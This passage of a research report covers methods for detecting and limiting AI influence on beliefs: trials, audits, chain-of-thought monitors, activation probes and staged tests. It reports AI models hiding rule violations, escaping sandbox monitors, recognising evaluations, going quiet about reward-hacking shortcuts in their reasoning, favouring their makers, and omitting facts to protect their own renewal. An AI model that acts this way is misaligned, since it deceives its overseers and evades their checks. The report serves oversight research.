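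Such a trial can detect influence by any route, including flattery and omission, because it measures only what people end up believing. For the same reason, it can't distinguish manipulation from teaching. People who consult an accurate adviser about vaccines should end up with different beliefs from people who don't. When researchers know the right answer, they can check which group is closer to it, but they can't do this for whether the grid adviser is safe, because nobody knows the answer.

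A trial also can't detect a bias that both groups' advisers share. Sabour and colleagues built all three of their advisers on GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that even the neutral one may have passed on the model's biases. And a trial covers only the beliefs researchers ask about. If they asked the board about gas and batteries while the adviser was changing the board's opinion of outside audits, they would miss the change.

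### Recording beliefs over time

Each board member could write down how likely they think it is that the adviser is safe, both before and after reading its report. They would then have a record of how much their estimates had changed and wouldn't have to rely on memory.

These records allow a test that needs no comparison group, because a rational listener's credence should stay the same on average over many separate questions. If a member's credence in the answer that suits the adviser rises by an average of 6 points over 50 questions, and the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance would rarely produce an average that large. Either she started out too sceptical or she isn't allowing for how the adviser selects its evidence. The average matters more than the number of rises, because a member who becomes slightly more confident after nine reports and much less confident after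 the tenth may be updating correctly.

Recording people's views before they see the AI's advice can also weaken its influence. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. This protects people, but a study that records views first may therefore underestimate the influence on people who go straight to the AI. The record also misses any earlier influence. If the adviser drafted last year's incident reports, the members' starting credences already reflect its work.

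Repeated surveys can track slower changes. Researchers question the same people every few weeks, along with a group that doesn't use the AI, so that they don't mistake the effect of the news for the effect of the AI. In their covert experiment, Velez and colleagues asked one question about UBI in each of seven weekly surveys. Each survey had more than 2,300 respondents, but the researchers detected no effect in any of them. They knew what the chatbot was arguing, when it had started and whom it was arguing with, none of which a public body monitoring ordinary chatbots would know.

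### Auditing the messages

An auditor can also look for influence in what the AI writes, possibly before it has changed anyone's mind. Some attempts are obvious. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Their own chatbot was much subtler, raising universal basic income (UBI) in about 3.4% of conversations with the covert group. An auditor reading 100 of those conversations at random would find about three brief mentions.

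Checking messages for false claims catches the simplest kind of deception, but a manipulative adviser may not need many false claims. In the financial conversations studied by Sabour and colleagues, the adviser that had the list of tactics fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies but used diversion in 23.1%.

To catch one-sided selection, the auditor needs the evidence the AI left out. Checking every sentence in the grid adviser's report of forty passed tests would reveal no errors, but an auditor with the complete test log would find the three failures from May. Even a complete log wouldn't include tests the adviser chose not to propose.

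Auditors can detect unequal treatment by asking the AI questions that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI.

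In another test, the researchers asked models how many spots there are on all the world's living giraffes, and said that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the answer exceeded a threshold. Most models tended to give answers that sent the money to the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its estimate several times until it fell below the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest. Its final answer of 36 million would look reasonable by itself. An auditor can see the bias only by comparing answers when a high number helps the good cause with answers when a low number does.

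A user usually can't compare her answer with other users' answers, because she sees only her own. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 experiments with 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Given identical requests, 8 of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. Some did so even when told to find the cheapest option, and they could infer a user's wealth from unrelated emails.

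Another risk is that the AI tells users what they want to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that cares about accuracy but also tilts its advice towards what the user wants to believe. Users who expect the tilt can correct for its direction, but they still learn less, because the advice responds less to the facts. An auditor could test for this by keeping the user's stated politics fixed and changing the facts in the question. If the advice hardly changes, it is a poor guide to the facts.

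Paired questions have a large practical advantage over surveys because the auditor can repeat them as often as she likes. Suppose the grid adviser recommends gas in 50% of its answers, but in 60% when told that gas plants would use its own software. An auditor would need to ask each version of the question about 390 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer can do that quickly, but a board member could not consider the same question afresh 390 times.

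These audits can show that the messages are biased, but not whether anyone believed them. They also depend on choosing the right detail to vary. Betley and colleagues point out that when a model gives the same answers to both versions, it may be unbiased, or its preferences may not involve the difference between them. The results apply to the board only if the adviser answers the auditor's questions the same way it answers the board's. And if the adviser is biased on only three of a hundred questions, an auditor who picks ten of them at random has a 73% chance of missing all three.

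Using another AI as the auditor can introduce a new bias. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from the same model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the names of more capable models, and mostly did not mention that the names had affected their grades.

### Automatic detectors

A service with millions of users produces too many messages for people to read, so a company might flag manipulative messages with a classifier, a program that sorts text automatically. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier tests of manipulation detection used simulated or debate-style conversations, and that the results of those tests don't correlate with real changes in people's beliefs. A classifier's accuracy on such a test is therefore a poor guide to whether it would catch the messages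 that change people's minds.

Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose it flags 90% of manipulative messages and 5% of innocent ones, and one message in a thousand is manipulative. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. The classifier could still help people choose which conversations to read, or notice that the share of flagged messages had doubled since the last update.

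A classifier trained to recognise familiar tactics might also miss an adviser that doesn't use them, and Sabour and colleagues found that a hidden aim was enough to influence people. An influencer can also use a classifier to make its messages less noticeable. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, a language model judged whether each mention of UBI seemed natural or forced. If a mention in the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

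### How many people a trial needs

Chance differences between two groups shrink as the groups grow, so a smaller effect takes more people to detect. If each group has *n* people, the difference between their averages has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A test at the usual 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still. Setting the effect *e* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

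*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *e*²

Detecting the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues found would require about 13,600 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size would require four times as many.

Researchers can manage with fewer people if they measure beliefs beforehand. Most of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences that existed before the experiment, and researchers can subtract the part that earlier answers predict. If those answers predict a share *R*² of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the required number is multiplied by 1 − *R*². Velez and colleagues used six earlier measures of each person's views on UBI, along with other information. Their reported margin of error implies that these removed roughly three quarters of the variance, which would reduce 13,600 to 3,400:

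| Effect to detect | Example | People per group without earlier measures | People per group if earlier measures predict three quarters of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | One open conversation about UBI | 120 | 30 |
| 0.17 SD | Paid discussions about social media | 540 | 140 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert argument | 13,600 | 3,400 |
| 0.005 SD | A shift of 0.5 SD in 1% of users | 628,000 | 157,000 |

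Velez and colleagues' main comparison included 2,566 people in total. If the true effect was 0.034, an experiment of that size would detect it only about 60% of the time, even with the more lenient one-sided test they used.

Suspicion was easier to detect than the change in beliefs. The covert group's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 0.13 standard deviations, nearly four times as much as their opinions changed. Fewer than 1,000 people per group would be enough to detect that rise, even without measuring them beforehand. Asking people whether a chatbot is trying to persuade them can therefore warn researchers of influence when they can compare large groups, although it won't show which beliefs have changed.

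The bottom row of the table shows how an AI could have a large effect on a few people without changing the average much. In the extreme case, it might influence only three key officials. A survey of the public would not detect this, and a trial with the officials themselves would be too small. Suppose a researcher randomly chooses one of the three to work without the adviser, and later that official opposes renewal while the other two support it. Even this result, the clearest possible, would be weak evidence. If the adviser had no effect and one official was going to oppose renewal anyway, the researcher had a one in three chance of picking that official.

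If two of the five board members worked without the adviser, even the clearest result would have a one in ten chance of arising by coincidence. Lowering that to 5% would take at least six people, divided evenly. Both figures assume that the members don't talk to one another, which a board has to do.

The researcher could randomise decisions instead of people, for example by withholding the adviser from half of the board's next 200 routine decisions. This might reveal a consistent bias, but it would miss an adviser that was neutral on routine decisions and misled the board only about its own renewal.

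### What a clean result means

Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser is influencing it improperly. It commissions a test that catches such influence 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 advisers like this one, 100 would be influencing their boards improperly and 900 would not. The test would clear 20 of the 100 and 855 of the 900. An adviser with a clean result therefore has a 20 in 875 chance, or about 2%, of improperly influencing its board.

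That calculation requires the test to be equally good at catching every adviser that is influencing its board. An adviser that knows about the test might confine its influence to questions the test doesn't cover. If the test then catches it only 5% of the time, which is no more often than it accuses an innocent adviser, a clean result is worthless:

| Chance that the test catches the influence | Probability of influence after a clean result |
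|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10.4% |

In the bottom row, a clean result slightly raises the probability of influence, because an adviser that carefully hides its influence triggers fewer alarms than an innocent one.

The board probably won't know how evasive its adviser is. Suppose half of the 100 influencers are careless and have the 80% chance of being caught, while the other half are evasive and have the 5% chance. A clean result then lowers the probability of influence from 10% to about 6%. More than four fifths of the influencers that pass are evasive, and nearly all of these evasive ones would pass the same test again. A different kind of test might catch some of them, if evading one test makes it harder to evade the other.

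Failing a test wouldn't prove that an adviser was an influencer either. Even with the 80% test, 45 innocent advisers would fail along with 80 influencers, so an adviser that failed would have a 36% chance of being innocent. The board would have good reason to investigate, but it might hesitate to switch off a system that the grid depends on.

### When everyone uses the same systems

Most of these methods compare people who use a particular AI with people who don't. As more people use the same few systems, non-users become harder to find. People who avoid AI may also differ from users in age, work or politics. The AI may still influence them indirectly, through friends and writers who have consulted it. If both groups come to share the AI's slant, the difference between them will shrink even as the AI's total influence grows.

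The control group in Velez and colleagues' experiment also used the chatbot, so the experiment measured the effect of the instruction to argue about UBI, not the effect of chatbots in general. Any lean in the underlying models would have affected both groups equally. The false consensus that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn about would be similarly hard to detect, because everyone in the comparison would already hold the shared view.

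A company could keep a comparison group by giving each new model to a random half of its users for a few months before releasing it to the rest. Researchers could then measure how the new model changed people's beliefs relative to the old one, but they would miss any lean the two models shared. The grid board might ask a board elsewhere, with a different adviser, to judge the same evidence. Disagreement would be a reason to investigate, but agreement would be less reassuring if both advisers had learned from the same texts.

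## Detecting influence by examining the AI system

Once everyone uses the same AI systems, researchers have few people left to compare, but they can still examine the systems. They would need to anyway, because they can't tell from people's beliefs or an AI's messages why the AI wrote what it did. When the grid adviser truthfully reports passing all forty tests since June, it might be answering a board member's question about recent tests, or trying to draw attention away from its failures in May. The sentence and its effect on the board would be the same either way.

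Evidence about that reason could come from the notes a model writes while it works, from the numbers it computes internally, or from how its behaviour changes when it would gain from influencing people. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well we can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report that drew on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned that this evidence could become harder to get.

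### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text and flags signs of trouble. This works because models need written notes for hard problems, much as people need paper for long multiplication, so a complicated plan is likely to appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring chains of thought for an intent to misbehave, but warns that this might not remain possible.

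For example, the forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. Its reasoning shows that it recognised a rule in its instructions and a way to follow it, broke the rule anyway and considered how to conceal this. Its answer to the user hid the violation, so anyone who read only the answer would have missed it.

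In broader tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning works better than watching only its actions. The leading models were mostly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

Persuasion is harder to monitor than many other kinds of misbehaviour. When an agent sabotages a program, the monitor can inspect the program as well as the reasoning, but when an adviser misleads the board with a true sentence, the sentence looks innocent and the reasoning may be the only clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

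### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One of these properties is the need to write things down. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Deciding which test results to leave out of a report probably takes a person less than 40 minutes, so an AI adviser might be able to do it without writing down its reasons. But skill at maths may not carry over to planning influence, and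 a plan that lasts for years would need far more thought than a single slanted sentence.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they would do this on their own.

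Watching a model's actions is not yet a good substitute. In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

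OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measures how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect, but Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

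This picture is less hopeful than the one from earlier in the year. In March, OpenAI called models' poor control over their reasoning good news, and found that control declined with more training after the initial stage. But at least one model was already an exception. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, but nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out.

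OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Yet its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend.

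### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

A developer that finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning might be tempted to train them away. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that did something like this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which earn a high score without properly doing the task, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from Google's safety report. The table sets the starting level of the first two measures to 100:

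| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts over time, when it was probably taking more. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46.

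In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about them. It was one small run, not part of any released model, but it supports Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. If a company penalised the grid adviser for mentioning the annual vote, the adviser might stop mentioning it but still write its reports to win the vote.

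Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer. This is measured by mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer. If the adviser is equally likely to recommend gas or batteries, the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets her predict the recommendation with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

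The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three kinds of model that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing the motive behind it. If an AI adviser prefers gas because gas plants would use the adviser's own software, the reasoning "The costs favour gas, so I'll recommend gas" still predicts its recommendation perfectly but hides that motive.

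### Classifiers on internal activations

As a model produces text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns in them. They record the activations while the model gives honest answers and while it gives deceptive ones. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights until deceptive answers score high and honest ones low. The trained probe then scores new answers.

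*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested this on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained probes on simple examples and then tried them on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading. When they set the threshold so that their probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

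If those rates held for the grid adviser, and 3 of the 1,000 reports it wrote in a year were deceptive, the probe would probably flag all 3, along with about 10 honest ones. The board's engineers could easily read 13 reports, and this would be much better than reading a random sample.

But the rates might not hold. Researchers can only train a probe on deception they can recognise, and the simplest examples are false statements. An adviser that misleads by reporting only selected true results might produce quite different activations. A probe might also respond when the adviser is honestly describing deception, such as fraud by a supplier. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered their probes promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence. The model they tested, Llama 3.3, is also much weaker than current models. In December 2026, AISI still thought other methods could not fully replace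 visible reasoning.

A probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a board that rents its AI adviser from a company would have to rely on that company, or on an outside auditor it lets in, to run the probe.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can use a probe to examine one answer at a time, or an audit to look for any hidden objectives the model pursues in general. They can test whether such audits work by giving a model a secret objective and challenging others to discover it.

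Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed automated raters would score highly, even where the raters' standards were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, looking for meaningful patterns in the model's activations and prompting the model to behave in revealing ways. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

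The planted objective closely resembles flattery, so this result is among the more relevant ones for influence on beliefs. It also suggests that the grid board could learn much less by questioning its adviser than an auditor with full access could. But the researchers planted the objective, so they knew when a team had the right answer. With a commercial model, a team that finds nothing can't tell whether there was nothing to find. An objective that a superintelligence actively protected might also be much harder to uncover than one researchers planted in a 2025 model.

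### Staged situations

Researchers can also create a situation in which influence would benefit the AI and observe how it behaves. For the grid adviser, they could invent a failed test and ask for a report. In half of the trials, they would also tell the adviser that its renewal is automatic. An adviser that was writing to win votes should leave out the failure less often in that half, while one that leaves out failures only from habit should do so equally often in both. The method doesn't require access to the model's internal reasoning, and it can detect deception by omission because the researchers know what belongs in the report.

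Staged tests still find misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) follows up the 2025 blackmail tests with four more failures in leading models: sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. But Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in Google's tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

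A good test result is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

For example, suppose the adviser misleads the board only when it believes that nobody is testing it, and it believes this in 4% of staged tests and 80% of real reports. It would then mislead the board 20 times as often in real use as in tests. Even if a hundred tests showed no deception, the deception rate could still be about 3% in tests, and therefore 60% in real use.

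The 4% figure is a pessimistic reading of the Mythos result, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way. If the adviser suspected a test just as often when writing real reports, the tests would still be a fair sample of its behaviour. Models can also mistake real systems for simulations, as they did in the 2026 incidents.

Researchers could compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. But this relies on the model writing down its suspicions, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model that recognises tests can therefore weaken the evidence from both its behaviour in tests and its written reasoning.

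### When there is no intention to find

All of these methods work best when the AI has an aim. If the grid adviser learned from the board's ratings to write reassuring reports, its reasoning might contain only sincere arguments for reassuring the board. A probe for deception might detect nothing, because nothing inside the model would correspond to an intention to deceive. In the staged test, the adviser would be equally reassuring whether or not its renewal was at stake. The researchers would correctly conclude that it wasn't trying to win the vote, but its reports would still be misleading.

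An audit has a better chance of finding such a habit if it includes the training data. An auditor might notice that the board had rewarded reassuring reports, even if no single report revealed the habit. Researchers would still need trials or surveys of people to measure how much the habit had changed the board's beliefs.

### Whether anyone has tried this on real persuasion

These methods have been tested on maths problems, programming, simulated sandboxes and staged work. None of the studies tested whether a method could detect an AI steering the beliefs of real people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, meaning harm people might do with the model, and covers loss of control separately. The persuasion experiments with real people measured changes in belief or looked for tactics in the messages, but did not examine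 the model's reasoning or activations for a hidden aim.

Researchers could combine the two in an experiment like those of Herdağdelen and colleagues or Sabour and colleagues, who assigned the advisers' aims themselves. Investigators who did not know the assignments could read each adviser's reasoning, or probe its activations, to try to identify which advisers had an aim. The researchers could then check whether the investigators caught the advisers that changed people's beliefs most. Even if they did, the same methods might miss a real adviser's aim, because an aim given in written instructions is probably easier to find than one learned in training.

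## Measures that limit an AI's influence on beliefs

A board that can't be sure of detecting its AI adviser's influence can still try to limit it. It could require the adviser to be accurate, write less or present both sides, and it could get a second opinion. The company that built the adviser could train it differently, and governments could ban some kinds of influence. Several of these measures work on today's chatbots, but some work only if the AI cooperates, and an adviser with its own aims might not.

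### Requiring the AI to be accurate

Costello and colleagues tested an accuracy requirement in their conspiracy-theory experiments, which had 3,996 American participants. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

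Three of the four experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o: a version without its safeguards, the standard version, and the standard version with an instruction to argue only with accurate and truthful claims. The fourth used four models that were newer then but are no longer current. Except where the researchers gave the accuracy instruction, they allowed the chatbots to lie. These are the results when the chatbot had to promote the theory:

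| Model | Average change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

When the three versions of GPT-4o argued against the theories, they lowered belief by 12.1, 12.9 and 11.0 points. Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok raised belief somewhat more than they lowered it, while Gemini did the opposite. But arguing for the truth produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory,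 compared with 7% when it argued for it.

The accuracy instruction made GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories roughly two thirds less effective and had no detectable effect on its debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, belief must have risen by about 8 points to produce the overall average increase of 4.6. Failures to promote the theory therefore explain a little under half of the reduction, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

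Even without an accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to argue in favor. The other three newer models usually followed the instruction to argue for the theory, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will argue for the truth by default.

People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. No model that promoted a theory increased that share by as much as 9 points, and chance could explain the increases. This caution might slow the spread of a false belief, but it wouldn't help if the belief affected a private decision, such as a board member's vote.

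### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy requirement does not stop an adviser from misleading people by choosing which true facts to present. Costello and colleagues found that in the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which GPT-4o promoted a theory, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Even when told to be accurate, the model could emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them.

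The grid adviser's statement that it has passed all forty tests since June would satisfy the same instruction. The board could require the adviser to leave an accurate overall impression, but only someone who knew about the three failures in May could enforce that requirement. If nobody but the adviser knew, the board would be relying on its honesty.

An instruction to be accurate also works only if the AI follows it. GPT-4o mostly did, and it could tell which claims were true, but an adviser with a reason to lie might ignore the instruction. Outside fact-checkers could enforce it for claims they can check, but a cleverer adviser would then shift to claims they can't check or to true but misleading ones. Fact-checking would still help the board, because lying is often the easiest way to mislead.

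### Corrections and second opinions

After each conversation that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told the participant that the chatbot had misled them. Another copy of the model then rebutted the chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

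In the fourth experiment, correcting the false claims that chatbots had made while debunking a theory did not undo the debunking, which suggests that people did not simply believe whichever chatbot spoke last. The researchers did not test whether a dishonest "correction" could undo the effect of an honest conversation, which is what a strategic adviser would attempt if the board consulted someone else first.

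The corrections also came immediately, from a model that knew what the first one had said and why. A second adviser to the grid board would have to discover for itself that something was missing, and if it used the same underlying model, it might have the same blind spots. Suppose it would catch 70% of misleading reports if it were fully independent. If it shared the first adviser's blind spot in half of all cases and caught nothing in those, it would catch only 35%. In the earlier example, misleading the board was no longer worthwhile once the risk of discovery reached one third, so a blind spot this large would leave the second adviser almost no margin of safety.

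The board would also have to pay for the second adviser and give it direct access to the evidence. If the first adviser were a superintelligence, the second would have to be capable enough to recognise the deception and have no reason to join in. A more elaborate version of the same idea has two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

### Limiting speed and length

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, limiting an AI to human speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by only about 30%, which left it about as persuasive as coached debaters, the best-prepared humans in the study.

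Software can enforce a length limit, such as 50 words, without the adviser's cooperation, however clever the adviser is. But a cleverer adviser could choose those 50 words better, and the limit also gives it an excuse to leave things out. For example, "All forty tests since June passed" is shorter than an honest account of the tests. The board would also lose useful information. A limit is therefore more suitable for a chatbot that talks to voters than for an adviser that reports on safety.

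### Presenting both sides and asking for the user's view first

A chatbot could give the best case for each answer instead of recommending one. In Velez and colleagues' paid discussions of social media, people who heard a one-sided account ended up with different opinions from people who heard a balanced one, which is some evidence that this matters. But giving both sides equal space can mislead when one side is wrong. For most of the theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments, it would have made a falsehood look like an open question. A strategic AI could also still influence people by arguing one side less well or by choosing which questions to present as having two sides.

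The adviser could also wait until the user has written down her own view. This weakened the influence of misleading advice in the trial with trainee teachers. But when analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment stated a preference before hearing the agent's view, the agent's lean still shifted their choices by 54 percentage points, compared with 72 across all decisions. The comparison is rough because it rests on few cases and the researchers did not randomly assign who stated a view first.

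Writing down a view takes a few minutes and doesn't require the adviser's cooperation. It helps most when people have their own information, which the grid board mostly lacks.

### Labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested whether telling people that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive, using messages about four policy proposals. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. This effect did not differ significantly between messages labeled as written by an AI, messages labeled as written by a human, and messages with no label. The result was similar for people with different levels of education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI.

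Other research has found that labels do have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that people are often more sceptical of a message when they know an AI wrote it. In one study, people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. Another study found that disclosing that an AI wrote the messages had little effect when they were tailored to the reader's personality.

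The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A reader can prefer a human author and still be persuaded by an AI's argument. A label might also matter more when people choose whose advice to follow than when they read an argument they can judge for themselves.

Labels are easy to add, and they can expose an AI that is pretending to be a person, as the accounts on Reddit did. They would not help the grid board, which already knows that its adviser is an AI. The board doesn't know whether the adviser has an aim, and a label wouldn't show that.

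### Training that does not reward changing the user's mind

Developers could also remove one incentive for an AI to influence beliefs. If the company trained the grid adviser on whether its forecasts came true rather than on whether the board liked its reports, training would no longer favour reassuring the board regardless of accuracy. Williams and Carroll's experiments suggest this could help, because their models were rewarded for user approval and learned to manipulate users as a result.

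The evidence is indirect, because those experiments show what models learn from bad rewards, not how well better rewards would work. Feedback would also be slower, since users rate an answer within seconds but the board may wait years to learn whether a safety assessment was right. A company that stopped training on approval might also lose customers to one whose chatbot flattered them.

Better rewards would help most against habits that nobody planned. They would help less against an agent that already had a lasting goal, because it would still have a reason to influence the people who could interfere with that goal. Penalising attempts at persuasion could even teach an AI to hide them. When Google accidentally penalised what a model wrote about shortcuts, the model mentioned them less but probably did not take fewer.

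### What the AI companies' frameworks cover

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks treat an AI that manipulates people for a user differently from one that does so on its own behalf.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind would then need a safety case before releasing the model. But the framework classifies harmful manipulation as misuse by people. It describes the threshold as exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the company expects that the harm would develop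 slowly and that society could defend itself.

Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for a model's own conduct. A model reaches this threshold if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company would then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model internally. An AI adviser that misled its overseers could fall under this threshold even if no person intended it to mislead them.

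Google DeepMind (2026) also measures how well a model's manipulation works and how readily the model engages in it. The second measurement is more relevant to a model acting on its own, but the manipulation threshold is defined only by ability.

OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in 2025, arguing that the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

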